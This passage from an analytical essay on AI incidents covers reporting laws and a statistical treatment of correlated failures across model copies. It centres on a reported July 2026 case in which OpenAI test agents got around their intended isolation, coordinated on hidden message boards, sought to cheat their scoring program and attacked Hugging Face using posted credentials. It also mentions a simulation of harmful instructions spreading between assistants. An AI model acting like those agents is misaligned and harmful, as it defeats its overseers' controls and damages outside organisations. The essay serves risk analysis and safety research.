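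Severity also affects which incidents enter a database. If worse incidents are more likely to make the news, the tail looks heavier than it is, as with published superspreading events. For AI incidents, the bias could also go the other way, because a company may settle a serious case quietly or victims may never learn that an AI system was involved.

### What reporting laws will add

News-based databases can't measure the chance that an incident is reported, and mandatory reporting would help with this. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require reports of serious AI incidents, but some of these requirements have not yet taken effect.

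- **European Union.** Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. Serious incidents include deaths and serious damage to health, property or the environment. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.
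- **California.** Since January 2026, developers of the most capable models have had to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The office is to publish anonymized summaries every year from 2027.
- **New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers of such models 72 hours to report a safety incident.

These duties should produce the first systematic counts of severe events, and the earliest public figures will probably come from California in 2027. The counts will be small, and a count of zero will be hard to interpret. If developers report every reportable incident, a year without a report would put a 95% upper bound of three a year on the incident rate, by the rule of three. If they recognise and report only half, the bound is six. Adding the three counts would be a mistake, because one incident may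 go to several authorities and each law defines a reportable incident differently.

None of the three new reporting duties requires developers to report how many queries their models answered or how many hours their agents ran, so the rate of incidents per unit of use will remain unknown. California's rules for test cars, by contrast, cover miles as well as collisions. Developers already have their usage figures and could publish them regularly, as Waymo does with its miles.

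## AI agents: incidents that strike many copies of a model at once

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task on its own. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages on an internal server, and many of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files on this message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

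According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been leaving messages for one another on the server since May, during training. Their traffic crashed the server on 4 July, and the messages were erased when engineers rebuilt it. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and a day later the new agents had a message board again. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them. The attack grew rapidly on 11 July. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

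### What independence would have predicted

If each of 1,200 agents joins an attack independently with probability 1%, about 12 join on average, and 30 or more join less than once in 100,000 tests. A forecaster who assumed 1% and independence would have considered 700 practically impossible. But we can't tell from the count alone which assumption was wrong, because independent agents that each join with probability 58% would also produce about 700.

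About 20% of the agents on the board had joined by early on 11 July, some 19 hours after the credentials appeared. If agents had kept joining independently at the same rate, the share would have reached about 30% by that afternoon. Instead, after one agent gained deeper access and others shared the method, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined, most of them quickly. Some may have taken part only briefly, and the investigators classified the records with AI tools they considered unreliable, but classification errors are unlikely to explain such a large jump.

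The 58% also applies only to agents that had found the board. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% found it and at most 3.5% joined the attack. The exact number of agents is not public, so outsiders can't calculate the exact rate per agent.

### Copies that share an uncertain failure probability

The simplest model of dependent failures gives all copies the same failure probability p and treats p itself as uncertain. Given p, the n copies fail independently. If p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with shape parameters a and b, the number of failures X has a beta-binomial distribution:

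P(X = x) = C(n, x) × B(x + a, n − x + b) / B(a, b)

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x copies out of n, and B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). The average failure probability is μ = a/(a + b). The intraclass correlation ρ, the correlation between the failures of two copies, is

ρ = Var(p) / (μ(1 − μ)) = 1/(a + b + 1)

Each copy adds μ(1 − μ) to the variance of X. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of copies adds another ρμ(1 − μ), so

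Var(X) = nμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is 1 for independent copies. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent copies that would provide as much information about μ:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With n = 1,200 and ρ = 0.01, the factor is 12.99 and the effective sample size is about 92. Adding more copies hardly helps, since even a million are equivalent to just under 100 independent ones. The table shows the effect for 1,200 copies with an average failure probability of 1%, so every row has 12 expected failures.

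| ρ | Effective sample size | Chance of no failures | Chance of 60 or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1 in 170,000 | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.01 | 92 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 64% | 6% |

Correlation between copies' failures makes both a clean record and a disaster more likely. At ρ = 0.1, most tests of 1,200 copies would show no failures, so a clean result is weak evidence of safety, as is a crash-free record when every car runs the same software.

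A correlation as small as 0.01 can result from a very strong shared cause. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Suppose copies fail with probability 2% under one setup and 0.02% under another, and a forecaster considers the two setups equally likely. Then the mean failure probability μ is 1.01%, the standard deviation of p is 0.99%, and the correlation ρ is about 0.01.

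If both probabilities were 100 times smaller, ρ would fall to about 0.0001, even though the choice of setup would matter just as much. For rare failures, ρ is roughly μ times the squared ratio of the standard deviation of p to its mean, so a value of ρ estimated from common mistakes cannot simply be applied to rare and dangerous ones.

The chance that most copies fail together also depends on the distribution of p. With μ = 1% and ρ = 0.01, the beta-binomial gives a chance of about 10⁻²⁸ that at least half of the 1,200 copies fail. Suppose instead that a single fault makes every copy fail with probability c, and that otherwise the copies fail independently at a low rate. With the same μ and ρ, c is about 1 in 10,000. Both models could fit a year of ordinary failures equally well, but their estimates of the chance that at least half the copies fail differ by a factor of about 10²⁴. An analyst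 who uses the beta-binomial for catastrophes has to justify the beta distribution, just as an analyst of incident sizes has to justify the assumed tail.

### What the copies have in common

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so they all share any tendency that comes from training. An update can also change every copy at once.

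The agents also had similar instructions and got their software from the same internal package server, which gave them a place to leave messages and a route to the internet. Many companies may likewise depend on one model developer or cloud provider, which is why insurers worry about losses that accumulate across their customers.

The tasks were another shared cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its creators estimate that 30–40% of all the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. A never-solved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. Agents with such tasks searched for ways to cheat, and most of the agents that joined the attack seem to have been looking for information about the program that would score them.

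Using several different models reduces ρ only if the models fail on different occasions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models from Meta did so 97% of the time. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly known connection, did so 99.87% of the time, and both were wrong on about 22% of all questions. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

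On the legal test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of questions. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, all 15 would have been wrong on only 0.003%. Faulty answer keys may account for some of the questions that every model got wrong, but they would not explain why the vote did worse than the best model.

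How often two models make the same mistake varies widely between pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often both models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. For four pairs of models on difficult science questions, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%.

None of these numbers is an estimate of ρ for harmful actions. Agreement among wrong answers can be high even if two models fail independently, because one wrong option may look more plausible than the rest. The third study's measure includes how often the models fail together, but it also changes with their error rates. Still, the studies show that a second model cannot be assumed to be an independent check. In the attack on Hugging Face, the remaining 5% or so of the agents ran on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public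 use.

### Common cause and contagion

Agents can fail together because they share a cause or because one influences another, and, as with negative binomial counts, the number of failures may not show which. Suppose copies act one after another, and each failure makes the next copy more likely to fail. If x of the first i copies have failed, let the next one fail with probability

(a + x) / (a + b + i)

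This is Pólya's urn, a classic model of contagion, and the number of failures after n copies has exactly the beta-binomial distribution given above. With μ = 1% and ρ = 0.01, the first copy fails with probability 1%, and if it does, the second fails with probability 2%. In the common-cause model, the probability rises because the first failure gives an observer information about p, whereas in the urn the first failure itself makes the second more likely. The data look the same under both models, but isolating the copies from each other would prevent the extra failures only in the urn.

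The July incident is evidence of both mechanisms. When OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the server, they erased every message on it. That would have ended any contagion through the board alone, but agents that started afterwards soon set up a new board. One of them had created a separate board about five hours before the main one, and the founder of the main board did not know about it. The tendency to communicate this way was therefore probably in the model's weights. OpenAI found that training had reinforced it, and traces its origin to training in which agents were supposed to work together.

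The attack itself is harder to explain without contagion, since the agents could not have used the credentials and methods so quickly if others had not posted them. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools label the reasons given in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to the labels, 97 joined to learn about the scoring program or gain access to it, 25 because they had received an assignment or were dividing up work, and 21 to help other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. Most plausibly, nearly all of the agents had a motive because of their shared situation, and the message board gave them the means to attack and prompted them to do so at that time.

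### How unequal is the spread between agents?

When incidents spread from one agent to another, an analyst can use epidemiology's offspring distribution, which here is the distribution of how many other agents each affected agent influences. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports a simulation of harmful instructions passing between AI assistants, in which 53% of affected assistants passed them to no other assistant and the 20% that passed them on most caused 69% of the spread.

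Small, closed simulations exaggerate some features of spread and hide others, so they cannot establish k for real deployments. In a closed group of 30 agents, at most 29 can catch something from another member, so the average number that each agent affects cannot exceed 29/30, however contagious the instructions are. A Poisson distribution with that mean implies that 38% of agents affect nobody and that the most prolific 20% cause 51% of the spread. The simulated figures of 53% and 69% therefore suggest some additional clustering, but less than they first appear to. Agents affected near the end of a run also have little time to affect others, so some of the agents recorded as affecting nobody would have done so later, as in records of unfinished outbreaks.

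The upper tail is missing because no agent can affect more than 29 others, whereas a document in a large company might reach thousands of agents. The researchers also decide who reads whose work, and k depends on that as much as on the model, just as k for COVID-19 depended on where people met. Small samples also bias estimates of k upward.

Real incidents have no such built-in limit, and the July records suggest that influence was very unequal among agents. One agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, compared with less than 0.1% if 1,200 agents had sent equal shares. Investigators picked 30 agents at random, and nine (30%, with an interval of about 15% to 50%) had at some point received work that originated with this agent. Its influence was therefore broad, though the exact extent is uncertain.

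Neither report gives an offspring distribution, and one would be difficult to calculate. Epidemiologists assign each patient a single infector, but an agent on a message board may have read hundreds of messages from dozens of others before it joined. A message also stays available after its author has stopped running. The board is more like a crowded venue than a chain of personal contacts, so any rule that assigns each agent one "parent" will partly determine the estimate of k.

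### When superspreaders infect superspreaders

The extinction formula in the section on SARS assumed that how many people someone infects does not depend on who infected them. Silva de Leonardi and Dalziel (2025), in *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading*, worked out what happens if it does. Let ν be the number of infections that a given case is expected to cause, and let R be the average of ν over the whole population. In their model, someone infected by a person with value ν_parent has an expected value of

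R + δ(ν_parent − R)

The actual ν then varies around this expected value according to a gamma distribution with dispersion parameter k. Setting δ = 0 gives the standard model. At δ = 0.1, a person infected by someone whose ν is ten above average has an expected ν one above average.

Even a small δ matters because, as with backward tracing, the person who infected a random patient is more infectious than the average case. When ν follows a gamma distribution with mean 1, that person's ν averages 1 + 1/k. For an outbreak to sustain itself, new cases must have an average ν of at least 1. At the threshold, then,

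1 = R + δ(1 + 1/k − R), so δ* = (1 − R) / (1 − R + 1/k)

If δ is above δ*, an outbreak can keep growing even though R is below 1, because R is an average over everyone who might be infected and the outbreak keeps reaching people who are more infectious than average.

| R | Threshold δ* at k = 1 | at k = 0.5 | at k = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

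Large outbreaks become more common as δ rises, even before it reaches the threshold. In simulations with R = 0.9 and k = 1, one outbreak in 100 exceeded about 100 cases when δ was 0 and about 1,000 cases when δ was 0.08. A low k makes the threshold easier to pass but also causes more chains to die out immediately, so the risk of a large outbreak may be highest at intermediate values of k.

Silva de Leonardi and Dalziel estimated δ from 47 of the transmission trees that Taube and colleagues collected. The median estimate was 0.13, and over two thirds were above 0.1. The trees are not a representative sample, and half of them have 32 cases or fewer. If the fitted model rules out negative values of δ, the average estimate will be above zero even when there is no correlation. The results make correlated superspreading plausible for diseases but leave its strength uncertain.

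Nobody has estimated δ for AI agents, but there are reasons to expect a positive value. Agents that coordinate others tend to exchange messages with other coordinators, and widely read documents often draw on other widely read documents. In July the founder of the message board handed its notes to an agent with a much larger computing budget, which became the leading coordinator described above. Agents that took assignments from it often delegated parts of them to others. A developer who measured only agents' average influence and found it below 1 could wrongly conclude that large outbreaks were impossible. Restricting what the most widely read agents can pass to one another would lower δ, even if it barely changed the average.

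### Data that could tell the explanations apart

Agents also differ from one another. In July, those with harder tasks and more computing time were more likely to join the board. An estimator has to separate the effect of these differences from that of a changing common cause and that of contagion, which lead to different predictions.

| | Plain variation | Common cause | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
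| Isolated copies | Failure rates follow each copy's task and budget | Many copies fail after the same change | One copy's failure does not affect the others |
| Timing | No bunching | Bunching without any contact | Failures follow contact with an affected agent |
| Cutting communication | No effect | No effect | Fewer failures |

One way to combine them is a model of the rate at which agent i, in group g, fails at time t:

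rate = vᵢ × [c_g(t) + Σⱼ sⱼ w(t − tᵢⱼ)]

The factor vᵢ is how prone agent i is to fail, and c_g(t) is the effect of everything its group shares, such as weights, prompts and updates. The sum covers the affected agents j whose messages agent i has read. Each adds an influence sⱼ, which fades according to w with the time since i read the message at tᵢⱼ. This is a self-exciting model like those used for terrorist attacks, but with the shared causes represented separately.

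Meagher and Friel (2025), in *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards*, fitted a related model to human conversations on r/ireland, a Reddit forum. Their data gave the time of each of 117,787 posts and comments, and what each reply answered. Posts made between 04:00 and 12:00 had an expected discussion size of about four, compared with about 2.5 for posts made between 15:00 and 02:00. This daily rhythm is a common cause, since it affects all posts at once. A model that left it out would attribute the difference to the posts themselves and underestimate k. Meagher and Friel could separate the rhythm from the variation between posts only because the forum recorded every reply link, which also showed that most posts received no replies.

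The July records are less complete in these respects. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of most actions, and nearly all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts came from agents that had used the board. Without the tens of thousands of other transcripts, they could not compare agents that read the messages with similar agents that did not. A usable dataset would list every agent, whether or not it did anything wrong, with its model version, prompt, tools, task and computing budget. It would also record what each agent read and when.

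An experiment would be more convincing than any of these records. A developer could run many groups of agents in a sealed environment, give each group the same mix of tasks, and choose at random which groups can communicate. The difference in failure rates between connected and isolated groups would measure how much failures spread through communication. The variation among isolated copies with the same setup would show how much failure rates vary without it. Changing the prompt for half of the groups would show how strongly a shared prompt acts as a common cause of failures.

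The weights are the hardest shared cause to study this way, because ten thousand groups running the same model count as only one observation, like cars on one software release. To estimate how much failure rates vary between models, the developer needs many independently trained models. Even with ten models whose failure rates were known exactly, the estimated variance would have a standard error of about 47% of the true variance if the rates followed a bell curve, and more if a few models were much worse than the rest. Successive models from one company also share data and training methods, so ten releases provide less information than ten independent models.
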